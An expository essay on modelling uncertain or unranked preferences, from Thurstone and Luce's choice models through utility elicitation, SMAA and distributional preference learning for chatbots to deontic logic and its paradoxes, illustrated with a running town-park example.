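In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. The impressions of A scatter around one mean and those of B around another, and the person picks whichever happens to be higher. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, then

P(A over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / s),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give a probability of one half.

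Duncan Luce proposed a simpler rule in 1959. Each option has a positive strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all options on the menu. If the strength of an option is exp(β × expected utility), the result is the model that AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that the choice is completely random when β is zero, and that the person picks the best option more reliably as β grows. They contrast this model with random-utility models, in which a person maximises randomly perturbed utilities. The two overlap, because a random-utility model produces Luce's rule when the perturbations are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution.

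Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the version closest to a set of utility functions in *Random Expected Utility* (2006). On each occasion, chance draws one expected-utility function from a distribution and the agent maximises it. Apart from a continuity condition, three properties characterise the choice frequencies that can arise in this way:

- Adding an option to the menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen.
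- Mixing the same lottery into every option on the menu leaves the frequencies unchanged.
- The agent only ever chooses options that are not mixtures of other options on the menu.

The last two properties rule out Boltzmann rationality. If someone with w = 0.5 and β = 0.84 chooses between A+ (worth 5.5) and B (worth 5), she picks A+ about 60% of the time. If each option is replaced by a coin toss between it and plan C, the gap between the options halves, and she picks the toss with A+ only 55% of the time. If the menu consists of A, B and a coin toss between them, all worth 5, she picks the toss a third of the time. An agent who draws a weight and maximises would pick the toss only if the weight were exactly 0.5.

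### Sixty percent of choices

Suppose a survey asks the town's residents to choose between A+ and B, and 60% choose A+. This figure has at least three explanations. Residents may have different but fixed weights, spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. A+ beats B when w is above about 0.458, and 60% of the weights lie above that point. Alternatively, each resident may draw a fresh weight from the same interval whenever someone asks. Or they may all have a weight of 0.5 and choose by Luce's rule, with β at 0.84.

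Nothing in the survey result favours one explanation over the others. More questions would help:

| Explanation | Choose A+ over B | Give the same answer twice | Choose A+ over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different fixed weights | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| A fresh weight each time | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| Same weight, Luce's rule | 60% | 52% | 60% |

The 52% is the chance that two independent answers agree (0.6² + 0.4²). Repeating the question therefore separates stable disagreement from both kinds of fluctuation, which is one reason experiments on imprecise preferences have people choose repeatedly.

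The last column matters more for the choice of representation. A+ is half a point better than A at every weight, so nobody who applies a weight consistently picks A. But Luce's rule uses only the size of the gap, and A+ is half a point ahead of both A and B. The rule therefore predicts that 40% of residents pick A over A+, even though A is worse in every respect. The same happens in Thurstone's model if the impressions of A and A+ vary independently, because independent noise, like ranges, leaves out the connection between the two plans. If the impressions vary together, s is zero for this pair and the better plan always wins.

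Luce's rule also keeps the odds between two options the same regardless of which other options are available. When A+, A and B are all available, it predicts shares of 43%, 28% and 28%, respectively. If residents instead have fixed weights, A gets no share, and A+ and B still split 60 to 40.

Even unlimited data of this kind cannot distinguish strong preferences with a lot of noise from weak preferences with little. A utility gap of 1 with β = 0.42 produces the same choices as a gap of 0.5 with β = 0.84. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people err systematically, for instance through loss aversion. They note that without some restriction on the errors, an observer could explain the same behaviour by supposing that people try to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

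### Uncertainty about one's own utility

In *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) trace random models of choice to attempts to allow for inconsistent choices. Their own theory instead assumes that a decision maker may not know her own utility function and may learn about it from experience, updating her probabilities by Bayes' rule as she would for any other unknown. The graduate who has no precise utility for life as a physician could assign probabilities to several possible utilities and revise those probabilities after a summer in a hospital.

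This treats experience as evidence about a utility she already had. If working in a hospital changes what she wants, her new attitude is little evidence of whether her old probabilities were right, and the theory would need to explain which utility function should govern the earlier choice.

More often, an adviser is the one who is uncertain. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) studies decisions about prenatal testing, where an outcome combines five things: which test a woman has, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether she loses the pregnancy, what she learns, and whether she can become pregnant again. That makes 108 outcomes, or 66 after removing the very unlikely ones. Interviewers could elicit about ten utilities an hour, and practitioners reported that inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions.

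If a woman's utility were a sum of separate contributions from the five attributes, nine numbers would determine all 108 utilities. But earlier attempts rarely found such a simple structure in real databases. Chajewska and Koller therefore let each contribution depend on a group of attributes. They assume that the population consists of several types of people, each with its own grouping, that the contributions within each type follow a normal distribution, and that a person's stated utilities equal her true ones plus random error. They estimate the model from a database of earlier interviews.

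The model keeps the two sources of variation apart. Suppose that the true utilities of some outcome have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 among people of one type, and that answers have an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new patient of this type says 0.9. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives

(0.9/0.01 + 0.6/0.04) / (1/0.01 + 1/0.04) = 0.84.

If she is tired and her error is 0.2, the estimate drops to 0.75 because the adviser trusts her less and relies more on what similar people have said. The adviser is now treating a frequency, the spread of utilities in a population, as uncertainty about one person. This is reasonable if she resembles the people in the database and has a settled utility for the outcome, but the method produces an estimate even if she has no settled utility.

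### Expected expected utility

In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) shows how to choose an option using a probability distribution over utility functions. The method computes each option's expected utility under every utility function, then averages these values, weighting each by the probability of its function. It chooses the option with the highest average. This average is called expected expected utility because it is taken over both outcomes and utility functions.

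In the park example, let w be uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.7. Its mean is 0.5, so each plan's expected score is its score at that weight, which is 5 for A and B and 4.8 for C.

C still has no chance of being the best plan, and it has the largest expected shortfall from the best plan, 0.8 compared with 0.6 for both A and B. C was the minimax regret choice because its worst shortfall, 1.4, was the smallest, but that worst case counts for very little once the weights have probabilities.

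The spread of the distribution has not affected the scores so far. Each plan's utility is linear in w, so any distribution with a mean of 0.5 gives the same scores, whether it puts all the probability on 0.5 or splits it evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. If the town has to choose immediately, it would make the same choice using a single utility function with w = 0.5.

### What it is worth to find out

The spread matters when the town can learn more before it chooses. If it knew w, it would build A when w was above 0.5 and B when w was below 0.5, and its utility would be 5 + 6 × |w − 0.5|. The average distance of w from 0.5 is 0.1, so the town can expect 5.6 if it learns w first, compared with 5 if it chooses now. Learning w is therefore worth 0.6 points. It would be worth nothing if w were certainly 0.5, and 1.2 points if w were either 0.3 or 0.7.

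The value of a question is the expected utility of choosing after the answer minus that of choosing now. In the park example, "is w above 0.5?" is again enough to settle the choice, so it is worth the full 0.6. An unreliable answer is worth less. If the town gets the question wrong 20% of the time, a "yes" raises the expected weight only to 0.56 and the expected utility of A to 5.36, so the question is worth 0.36. The adviser should ask it if the effort of answering lowers utility by less than 0.36.

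Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, build a procedure from this. The adviser asks the question with the highest value at each step and stops when the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a threshold. For the town, that loss starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.24 after the unreliable answer, so with a threshold of 0.3 the adviser would stop after that answer.

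Boutilier objects that looking only one question ahead can end the interview too soon. Suppose that A is worth 5 and that a plan with a lake is worth 8 if the town likes both boating and swimming, but nothing otherwise. The town has an independent one in two chance of liking each, so the lake's expected utility is 2. Learning that the town likes boating would raise this to 4, which is still less than 5, so asking only about boating cannot change the decision and seems worthless. The same is true of swimming. But asking both questions is worth 0.75, because there is a one in four chance of gaining 3 points.

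Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole interview in advance as a sequence of actions, in which each question carries a penalty and the final recommendation ends the process. The unknown state is the utility function, which never changes. Because there are infinitely many possible functions and questions, the mathematics is hard, and he relies on approximations.

### How the unranked pair disappears

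Averaging gives each option a single number, so the resulting ranking is complete. The town had not ranked A and B, but it is now indifferent between them because both average 5. It also prefers A+, which averages 5.5, to B, although the example began by assuming it had no such preference.

This settles the disputes about unranked options. A town that maximises expected expected utility refuses to swap A+ for B, so the money pump never starts. In Hare's coin toss, it chooses the lottery with the improved plans, which has an expected expected utility of 5.5, against 5 for the other lottery. The town still prefers the toss between A and B to C, but it also prefers each of A and B to C, so its preference no longer violates Negative Dominance.

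Whether this works depends on why the number was missing. If the town has a true weight that it hasn't yet discovered, half a point should be enough to settle its choice between two plans that otherwise look equally good. Similarly, someone who has no idea which of two sealed envelopes contains more money would prefer whichever one had an extra dollar attached. But if a pay rise in one career leaves the choice between lawyer and clarinettist just as open as before, the person choosing isn't maximising an average over the utility functions she might have.

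If there is no fact about how much marsh a football pitch is worth, it is unclear what the probabilities are about. If a uniform distribution expresses ignorance, it is unclear what the planners are ignorant of, and the results depend on which quantity they choose to treat as uniform. Instead of w, they could use the exchange rate w/(1 − w), the number of wildlife points that one recreation point is worth, which runs from 0.43 to 2.33. A uniform distribution over this rate gives A a 70% chance of being better than B, and the expected scores become 5.33 for A and 4.67 for B, which puts B below C. A uniform distribution over the number of recreation points that one wildlife point is worth would give B the 70% chance instead, even though all three distributions cover the same weights.

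### The scale of each function

Suppose now that w is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. The averages are again 5, 5 and 4.8. Next, double every score at w = 0.7. As before, doubling leaves that function's preferences unchanged, but the averages change:

| Plan | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.7 | Average | Average after doubling at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 8.1 |
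| B | 6.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| C | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

C was below B and is now above it, and A, which was tied with B, now ranks first by a wide margin. Doubling the function has the same effect as making it twice as likely relative to the other one, since a probability of 2/3 for w = 0.7 on the original scale gives the same ranking. We therefore can't tell from the town's choices between plans and lotteries whether a weight is probable or its function has a large unit.

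Adding a constant to one utility function doesn't change how expected expected utility ranks plans, because it shifts every plan's average by the same amount. The functions must share a unit but, as with minimax regret, they don't need to share a zero point.

Practitioners usually settle the problem by convention. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (1998), which sorts people into groups with similar utilities, requires utility functions to have the same zero and scale before it compares them, and assumes that those in its database do. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two conventions for weighted sums, making either the weights or their squares add up to 1. It calls the two equivalent, which is true for its purpose of finding the direction of one person's preferences.

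The two normalizations can give different results when utility functions are averaged. Let w be 0.3 with probability 1/3 and 0.6 with probability 2/3. If the weights add up to 1, A and B tie at 5. If their squares add up to 1, each function is divided by the length of its weight vector (0.76 and 0.72), and A beats B by 6.84 to 6.78. The margin is small, but it comes from the normalization rather than the town's preferences.

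Boutilier (2003) looked to the axioms of decision theory to determine when expected expected utility makes sense. His earlier model illustrates what an answer needs, because all its possible utility functions have the same best and worst outcomes, scored 1 and 0. As in the procedure with tea and coffee, the score of any other outcome is the probability of getting the best outcome, rather than the worst, in a gamble that would be just as good. Averaging the scores is then an ordinary probability calculation. If the adviser thinks an outcome's score is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, the outcome is like a coin toss between a 60% and an 80% chance of the best outcome, which amounts to a 70% chance.

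The argument requires that all the functions share a best and a worst outcome, and that each of those outcomes be worth the same whichever function is the true one. The first requirement is easy to check, and the original scale of the park example meets it, with 10 points on both goods as the best outcome and none on either as the worst. The second is harder to check because no choice among lotteries provides evidence about it. A town that puts most weight on sports might benefit twice as much from a perfect park as a town that puts most weight on wildlife, in which case the doubled scale is the right one. Boutilier mentions in a footnote that averaging needs "calibration assumptions", and suggests that a worried reader think of the utilities as sums of money.

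### The same problem with moral theories

Philosophers meet this difficulty when they ask how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. A natural proposal, which requires a common scale, is to give each theory a probability, score the available actions under each theory, and choose the action with the highest expected score. A theory that counts total happiness may produce differences in the millions, while one about keeping promises has no obvious unit. The method used to convert between their scores therefore largely determines which action is chosen.

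One response is to scale every theory so that its best and worst options get the same scores. The result then depends on which options are included. Applied only to the available plans, this method gives A and B an average of 0.5 each when w is either 0.3 or 0.7, with C slightly behind. Adding the larger marsh, which scores 1 for recreation and 10 for wildlife, stretches the range more at w = 0.3 than at w = 0.7. A still gets 0.5, but B drops to 0.36, so the extra plan breaks the tie between them. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord have argued for equalising the variance of each theory's scores instead of the range, but that also requires deciding which options to include.

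A forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, approaches a related question by considering an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. Defining the functions over complete outcomes creates far too many of them. If one action leads to a single world with certainty and the only other leads to a complicated lottery over many worlds, the choice depends only on the value of the first world and the expected value of the lottery. Functions that agree on both values are interchangeable for this decision, but they may have very different ranges over all the worlds, so scaling them over outcomes can stop them from being interchangeable.

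One can avoid comparisons, and the need for a scale, by following the most probable theory, but the other theories then have no influence on the decision. For the town, a 51% chance that w is 0.3 would be enough to choose B, whatever was at stake if w were 0.7.

### The probability of being best

Other rules use the distribution without averaging the utilities. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, or SMAA, which Risto Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, turns the usual question around. It asks how much of the distribution would support each option. A computer draws weights many times, ranks the options each time, and counts how often each option takes each place. With w uniform from 0.3 to 0.7, the result for the park is:

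| Plan | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| B | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| C | 0% | 83% | 17% |

SMAA also gives the average weight among those that put an option first, which is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A council member can read this as a description of the kind of town that should build each plan. (One can count in the same way over rankings that reason permits, instead of over utility functions.)

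Each draw compares scores only within one function, so doubling a function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the table. The first column refines E-admissibility by giving the total probability of the weights at which each plan is best. Someone still has to choose the probabilities, and the uniform distribution over exchange rates would have changed the first column to 70% and 30%.

Counting how often each option is best ignores the size of the differences, so similar options take wins from each other. For example, a second sports plan with 8.6 for recreation and 1 for wildlife would beat A when w is above 0.625. B would still be best in half the draws, but A would win only 31% and the new plan 19%. B would then look like the clear favourite, though nothing has changed between A and B. Comparing options two at a time avoids this but can produce cycles. If three equally likely utility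 functions rank the options as x, y, z, as y, z, x and as z, x, y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with probability 2/3.

Sundgren (2010), in *Expected Utility from Multinomial Second-order Probability Distributions*, combines the two approaches. He ranks options by expected expected utility and then calculates how probable it is that the higher option really is at least as good. His invented example has four options in which both the probabilities and the utilities of the outcomes are uncertain. Their scores can lie anywhere from 0 to 64:

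| Option | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| C | 11 to 57 | 31.3 |
| A | 6 to 51 | 28.9 |
| D | 0 to 63 | 28.8 |
| B | 3 to 49 | 26.2 |

(These letters do not refer to the park plans.) The ranges all overlap, so choosing among the options requires a further rule. Maximin would select C, while a rule based on the highest possible score would select D. Sundgren finds a probability of 0.60 that C does at least as well as A, and cautiously recommends C. The probability that A does at least as well as D is only 0.52, and that figure includes ties, so the order of the two is practically undecided.

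His calculation multiplies the probabilities of the two scores, which is correct only if the scores are independent. In the park example, where they aren't, A's score is spread evenly from 3.8 to 6.2 and A+'s from 4.3 to 6.7. Multiplying would give A+ a 69% chance of scoring higher than A, although it is certain to score higher. Like ranges, separate probability distributions for each option leave out how the scores depend on each other.

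### Belief distributions

In *Modeling Indeterminacy In Decision Situations*, Ekenberg and Thorbiörnson (1997) built a general theory for agents whose probabilities and utilities are both imprecise. The agent starts with statements such as "the probability of this outcome is over 40%" or "this outcome is better than that one", which Mats Danielson and Ekenberg had shown how to translate into inequalities. The solutions to these inequalities form a set, as with sets of utility functions. But an agent may not believe equally strongly in every solution, so Ekenberg and Thorbiörnson add a density over the solutions, which they call a global belief distribution.

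People can't state a density over dozens of variables at once, but they can say something about each variable separately. Each such statement is a local belief distribution. A global distribution, which covers all the variables together, determines the local ones, but many global distributions have the same local ones, so the theory works with a set of global distributions. In the park example, the local distributions for A and B are both uniform from 3.8 to 6.2, but they don't show that B is low exactly when A is high. If the scores were independent, the expected score of the better plan would be 5.4 instead of 5.6, and finding out which plan is better would be worth 0.4 instead of 0.6.

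To compare options, the theory reduces each distribution to its centroid, its mean in every variable. One of Ekenberg and Thorbiörnson's examples puts belief on three values of an unknown number: 0.1 on 0.3, 0.4 on 0.6 and 0.5 on 0.7, which gives a centroid of 0.62. If the number were the town's weight w, A would score 5.72, C 4.8 and B 4.28. Centroids make the calculation fast because the centroid of a global distribution consists of the centroids of its local ones, however the variables are connected.

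*A Deterministic Algorithm for Solving Imprecise Decision Problems* (Younes and Ekenberg, 2000) deals with the contradictions that arise when an agent states local beliefs one by one. Suppose the centroids for the probabilities of three exclusive outcomes are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, which add to 1.3. The algorithm moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints, here 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. It can also relax some of the agent's statements, at a penalty the agent sets, because those statements may be as mistaken as the distributions. If the agent gives only a range, the algorithm assumes a symmetric distribution and uses the midpoint.

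For the town this means w = 0.5 and a complete ranking, so the reduction to centroids defeats the purpose of the richer representation. Younes and Ekenberg admit that much of the information is lost. They propose searching for values that the agent finds highly credible but that would make another option the best. In the park example, this search would immediately find weights on both sides of 0.5. The more serious gap, which they also concede, is that belief distributions lack an intuitive interpretation, so an agent has little guidance in stating one. A bet can in principle test a probability for rain, but it is hard to say what would test a belief intensity for w if no weight is the true one.

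### One score for many raters

Confusing noise with disagreement has become a practical problem in machine learning. Chatbot developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a model that gives each answer one score. The model assumes that people choose by a version of Luce's rule, and it treats all disagreement as noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this method usually pools the judgments of many people and overlooks differences in their values.

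In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked out what the score measures when the data leaves out something that affects the raters' choices, such as who the rater is. They call this missing information "hidden context". If every pair of options is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by the share of comparisons that each one wins, a voting method known as the Borda count. This happens because the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number, and an option with a higher score always has more predicted wins.

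This ranking can differ from expected expected utility. Suppose 60% of the raters have a weight of 0.52 and the rest have a weight of 0.3, and they compare only A and B. The majority slightly prefers A, by 5.12 to 4.88, while the minority strongly prefers B, by 6.2 to 3.8. The average utility is 4.59 for A and 5.41 for B, but A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, because a comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen plan is. The average depends on the assumption that both groups' scores have a common unit.

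If half the raters have a weight of 0.3 and half a weight of 0.7, then A, B and C each win half of their comparisons with the others. All three get the same score, as they would if every rater were indifferent and tossed a coin.

Distributional preference learning fits a distribution of scores for each option instead of one score. Comparisons can reveal the spread even though nobody reports a number. Suppose the raters also compare the plans with two plain parks, one scoring 4.3 on both goods and the other 5.3. C always beats the first and never beats the second, so its value must lie between theirs. A beats each plain park half the time. No single value explains that without noise, but a distribution half below 4.3 and half above 5.3 does.

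In their main experiment, the three researchers trained a model on comparisons of chatbot answers. Some raters had compared the answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the researchers did not tell the model which was which. The learned distributions helped to identify where the two aims conflicted. The researchers then tried prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Ranking the answers by a low point of each distribution, instead of its mean, made the model favour harmful answers less often. This cautious rule is related to maximin and would choose C in the park example.

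Caution of this kind may suit a chatbot that has to serve people who disagree about safety, but it is a choice about how to treat disagreement that cannot be derived from the data. The method also learns a separate distribution for each option and treats the scores as independent, so it has trouble representing that every rater prefers A+ to A when the two distributions overlap almost entirely.

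## Obligatory, permissible and forbidden

A council may decide on a park without scoring any plan, by declaring some plans acceptable and others not. Deontic logic is the study of such verdicts, and its basic terms are "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden". Verdicts have no zero or unit, so they avoid the problem of normalisation. But they don't show how much better one option is than another, and often they don't even show which is better.

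### Three verdicts from one operator

Write O p for "it is obligatory that p", where p is a statement such as "the town builds plan B". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, logicians usually define the other terms from this one:

- p is permissible when not-p is not obligatory.
- p is forbidden when not-p is obligatory.
- p is optional when neither p nor not-p is obligatory.

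Every statement is then exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional, as long as p and not-p are never both obligatory. The definitions have the same form as those of necessity and possibility, where p is possible when not-p is not necessary. Unlike a necessary statement, an obligatory one can be false, because people often break their obligations.

Standard deontic logic, which descends from a system that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951, adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic:

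- If O(p → q) and O p, then O q.
- If O p, then not O(not-p).
- If p is a logical truth, then O p.

The third principle is mainly a technical convenience. It implies that obligations existed before there was anyone to have them. Together with the first, it yields a rule called inheritance: if p logically implies q, then O p implies O q. Most of the system's problems come from this rule.

### What holds in all the best worlds

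The usual semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go, and treats some of them as acceptable. A statement is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permissible if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. One can take the acceptable worlds as given, or rank all the worlds and count only the best as acceptable. Both methods give the same logic if the ranking is complete and transitive and has at least one best world.

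In the park example, each of the five plans is treated as one world. If the town has settled on w = 0.4, B+ has the highest utility, 6.1, so building B+ is obligatory and building any other plan is forbidden. These verdicts are the same at every weight from 0.3 up to 0.5, and they would not change if C were worth nothing.

Five plans can be ranked in 541 ways if ties are allowed, but there are only 31 possible sets of best plans, so knowing only which plans are best loses information about the ranking. For example, B+ is the only best plan in 75 of the rankings, and infinitely many utility functions fit each of those.

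### Duties after a breach

Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that dividing worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones is too coarse. His example consists of four statements:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. With g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", the natural translation is O g, O(g → t), not-g → O(not-t), and not-g. But the first two imply O t and the last two imply O(not-t), which is a contradiction.

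Translating the two conditional statements in the same way doesn't help. If the third statement becomes O(not-g → not-t), it follows from the first, because "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" is trivially true in every world where he goes. If the second becomes g → O t, it follows from the fourth, because a conditional that begins "if he goes" is trivially true when he doesn't go. The third statement is about the best that Jones can do once he has failed to go, and standard deontic logic doesn't distinguish better from worse among unacceptable worlds.

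The usual solution is to treat conditional obligation as a basic notion. Sven Danielsson and Bengt Hansson developed this approach in the late 1960s, and David Lewis soon took it further. The formula O(q | p) means "q is obligatory, given p", and it is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent, 2021) applies this to Chisholm's example. The best world is the one where Jones goes and tells his neighbours, and the worst is the one where he tells them but stays at home. The worlds where he goes without telling them, or does neither, lie in between. Jones ought to go, and he ought to tell them if he goes. But among the worlds where he stays at home, the best is the one where he doesn't tell them, so he ought not to tell them if he stays. All four statements can therefore be true together.

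A drawback of the repair is that we can no longer infer a duty from a conditional duty just because its condition is true. Jones isn't going, and if he isn't going he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is. But it doesn't follow that he ought not to tell them, because in the best world overall he goes and tells them. Many logicians therefore allow the inference only when the condition is settled, for example when Jones has missed the last bus. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, add a necessity operator to logics of this kind, which helps to separate duties within a fixed context from ordinary conditional duties.

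Allowing the inference without restriction leads to a different problem, which James Forrester pointed out in 1984. If Doe is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. The fact that he will kill her would then imply that he ought to kill her gently, even though he could still avoid killing her.

### Recovering a ranking from verdicts

Conditional obligation recovers much of the information missing from the unconditional verdicts. Following Lewis, we can define X as at least as good as Y if X is permissible when the only options are X and Y. The five park plans form ten pairs, and the verdicts on these pairs are enough to recover the whole ranking, which at w = 0.4 is B+, B, A+, C, A. The ranking then determines the verdict for every larger menu.

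This assumes there are finitely many options. If every plan could be improved, there might be no best plan, and every statement would then count as obligatory because there would be no best world where it was false.

Conditional verdicts still leave out the distances between the options. B leads A+ by 0.7 points at w = 0.4 and by 0.1 at w = 0.45, but all the conditional verdicts are the same at both weights. Conditional verdicts on outcomes therefore contain exactly as much information as an ordinal utility function. Giving cocoa a cardinal score required lotteries, and the outcomes here are certain.

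### When either plan is permissible

So far the ranking has been complete. If the town has not settled on a weight and leaves A and B unranked, "best" can mean two things. Parent, using terms from the economist Amartya Sen, calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. In a complete ranking, the optimal and maximal options are the same. When A and B are unranked, both are maximal but neither is optimal.

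If obligations depend on optimal options, the verdicts become absurd. There is no optimal plan in the menu of A and B, so every statement is true in all the optimal worlds. The town must build A, must build B, and may build neither. Using maximal options avoids this, because either plan is then permissible. But either plan would also be permissible if the town were indifferent between them. Adding the small improvement A+ separates the two attitudes:

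| Menu | Indifferent between A and B | A and B unranked |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | Both permissible | Both permissible |
| A+, B | A+ obligatory | Both permissible |
| A, A+, B | A+ obligatory | A+ and B permissible, A forbidden |

Without A+ or a similar plan, there may be no way to tell from the verdicts whether the town is indifferent among the plans or leaves them unranked. If A, B and C are the only plans, each pair is unranked, so every plan is permissible in every menu. The verdicts would be the same if the town were indifferent among all three.

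Parent uses a model with the same structure as A, A+ and B to show that two principles fail when some options are unranked. The first is that "at least as good", defined by what is permissible, is transitive. A is permissible against B, and B against A+, but A is not permissible against A+. The second is that doing something permissible does not change one's other obligations. When all three plans are available, the town must not build A, but it may turn down A+ because it may build B instead. Once it has turned down A+, it may build A.

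This is how the town lost half a point to the developer who offered it two swaps. Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down amounts to keeping A forbidden.

A list of conditional verdicts can also contain more information than a ranking of the plans. Under E-admissibility, C can be permissible when the only alternative is A, and also when the only alternative is B, but forbidden when both are available. No ranking can produce this pattern if the permissible plans are the maximal ones, meaning those that no available plan ranks above. If A or B ranked above C, then C would also be forbidden when that plan was the only alternative.

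### A rule for the park

Verdicts don't have to come from preferences. Suppose a conservation law requires any park on the site to score at least 2.2 for wildlife. A scores 2, so it is forbidden. A+ (2.5), C (4.8) and B (8) are permissible. The law doesn't determine which of these three is best, and no fact about w would change its verdicts.

Under the law, a permissible plan must be acceptable but need not be the best. The law still permits B when B+ is available, although the town prefers B+ at every weight. If the town first rules out the plans the law forbids and then applies its preferences to the rest, the status of a remaining plan can change. For example, E-admissibility forbids C when A and B are both available, but permits C once the law has ruled out A.

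A rule of this kind also doesn't guarantee that any option is permissible. Suppose the town has promised to open a park this year, only plan A can be ready in time, and the law forbids building A. The town is then obliged both to build A and not to build it. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. Dropping the principle that rules out conflicts would not be enough alone, because the two duties would still combine into a duty to build A and not build it. A contradiction implies everything, so by inheritance everything would be obligatory.

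Logicians have blocked this result by refusing to combine duties, by limiting inheritance, or by changing the logic of negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each change also blocks some harmless inferences. If you must visit Tom, and must give him a letter if you visit him, you should be able to conclude that you must give him the letter, even if two of your other duties conflict. More recent systems suspend the standard principles only for the duties that conflict.

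### The letter in the fire

In 1941, Alf Ross pointed out a consequence of inheritance that seems wrong even when there is no conflict. Suppose you ought to mail a letter. "You mail the letter" implies "you mail the letter or burn it", so by inheritance you ought to mail it or burn it. You could apparently fulfil this second duty by burning the letter.

Some philosophers accept the inference from "you ought to mail the letter" to "you ought to mail it or burn it", and say it sounds wrong because someone who knows the first would mislead you by telling you only the second. In the best-worlds semantics, an obligatory statement is only a necessary condition for the best result, and meeting such a condition does not in itself earn credit. This defence works for Ross's letter, but inheritance has other strange consequences. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then it ought to be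 the case that Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him. By inheritance, it ought to be the case that Smith has been robbed.

Other logicians give up inheritance and define duties directly in terms of preferences. In *Deontic modality based on preference*, Osherson and Weinstein (2014) count p as obligatory if p is better than not-p. To judge which is better, the agent imagines the situation most like her actual one in which p is true, does the same for not-p, and compares their utilities.

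Their example for Ross's inference is someone who could give to the Red Cross or pinch the cat. Suppose giving is worth 5, pinching the cat is worth −1, and doing neither, as she is now, is worth 0. Giving is obligatory because 5 is more than 0. The statement that she gives or pinches the cat is true in situations where she does either. The one most similar to her current situation differs in only one way, which may be that she pinches the cat. If so, the statement is worth −1 and its negation is worth 0, so it is not obligatory.

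The definition also means that a duty to do two things doesn't imply a separate duty to do each one. A medical team may have a duty to give an anaesthetic and make an incision, but it doesn't follow that they ought to make an incision, because they may have forgotten the anaesthetic.

Osherson and Weinstein even reject the first principle of standard deontic logic. It may be obligatory that you call this evening if you promise to, and obligatory that you promise. But they hold that you have no duty to call if you haven't promised. Chisholm's four statements are consistent in their system, and because Jones isn't going, it follows that he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is. The same inference yields Forrester's conclusion about Doe.

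Their system avoids Ross's paradox, but it gives each situation a single number, so it can't represent a town that leaves A and B unranked.

A more flexible approach requires only that duties and preferences fit together. Sven Ove Hansson (2002), in *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, proposes that whatever is better than something permissible is also permissible. Equivalently, if preferences are complete, whatever is no better than something forbidden is also forbidden. This explains why Ross's inference fails. A duty to mail or burn the letter would forbid leaving it on the desk. The duty to mail the letter forbids not mailing it, but leaving it on the desk is one of the better ways of not mailing it, so leaving it there need not be forbidden.

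Hansson, in *Situationist Deontic Logic*, tests such principles on a single situation with a fixed set of alternatives, and argues that standard deontic logic goes wrong even there. His principle is plausible for duties that come from the same values as the preferences, but it can fail for duties that come from the conservation law. Suppose a stadium plan scores 10 for recreation and 2.1 for wildlife. The town prefers it to A+ at every weight, with overall scores of 4.47 against 4.3 at w = 0.3 and 7.63 against 6.7 at w = 0.7. But the law forbids the stadium and permits A+. To save the principle, one would have to say that the relevant preferences already take the law into account.

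### Acts beyond duty

People often seem to do more than duty requires, which would be impossible if only the best options were permissible. Someone who borrows a friend's car must return it by the agreed time, and buying the friend dinner as well is an optional kindness. Deontic logicians long called whatever is neither obligatory nor forbidden "indifferent", but the dinner isn't a matter of indifference.

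The word "ought" raises a related problem. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice. But if "ought" expresses obligation and "can" expresses permissibility, the sentence is a contradiction, because it would mean that attending is both obligatory and not obligatory.

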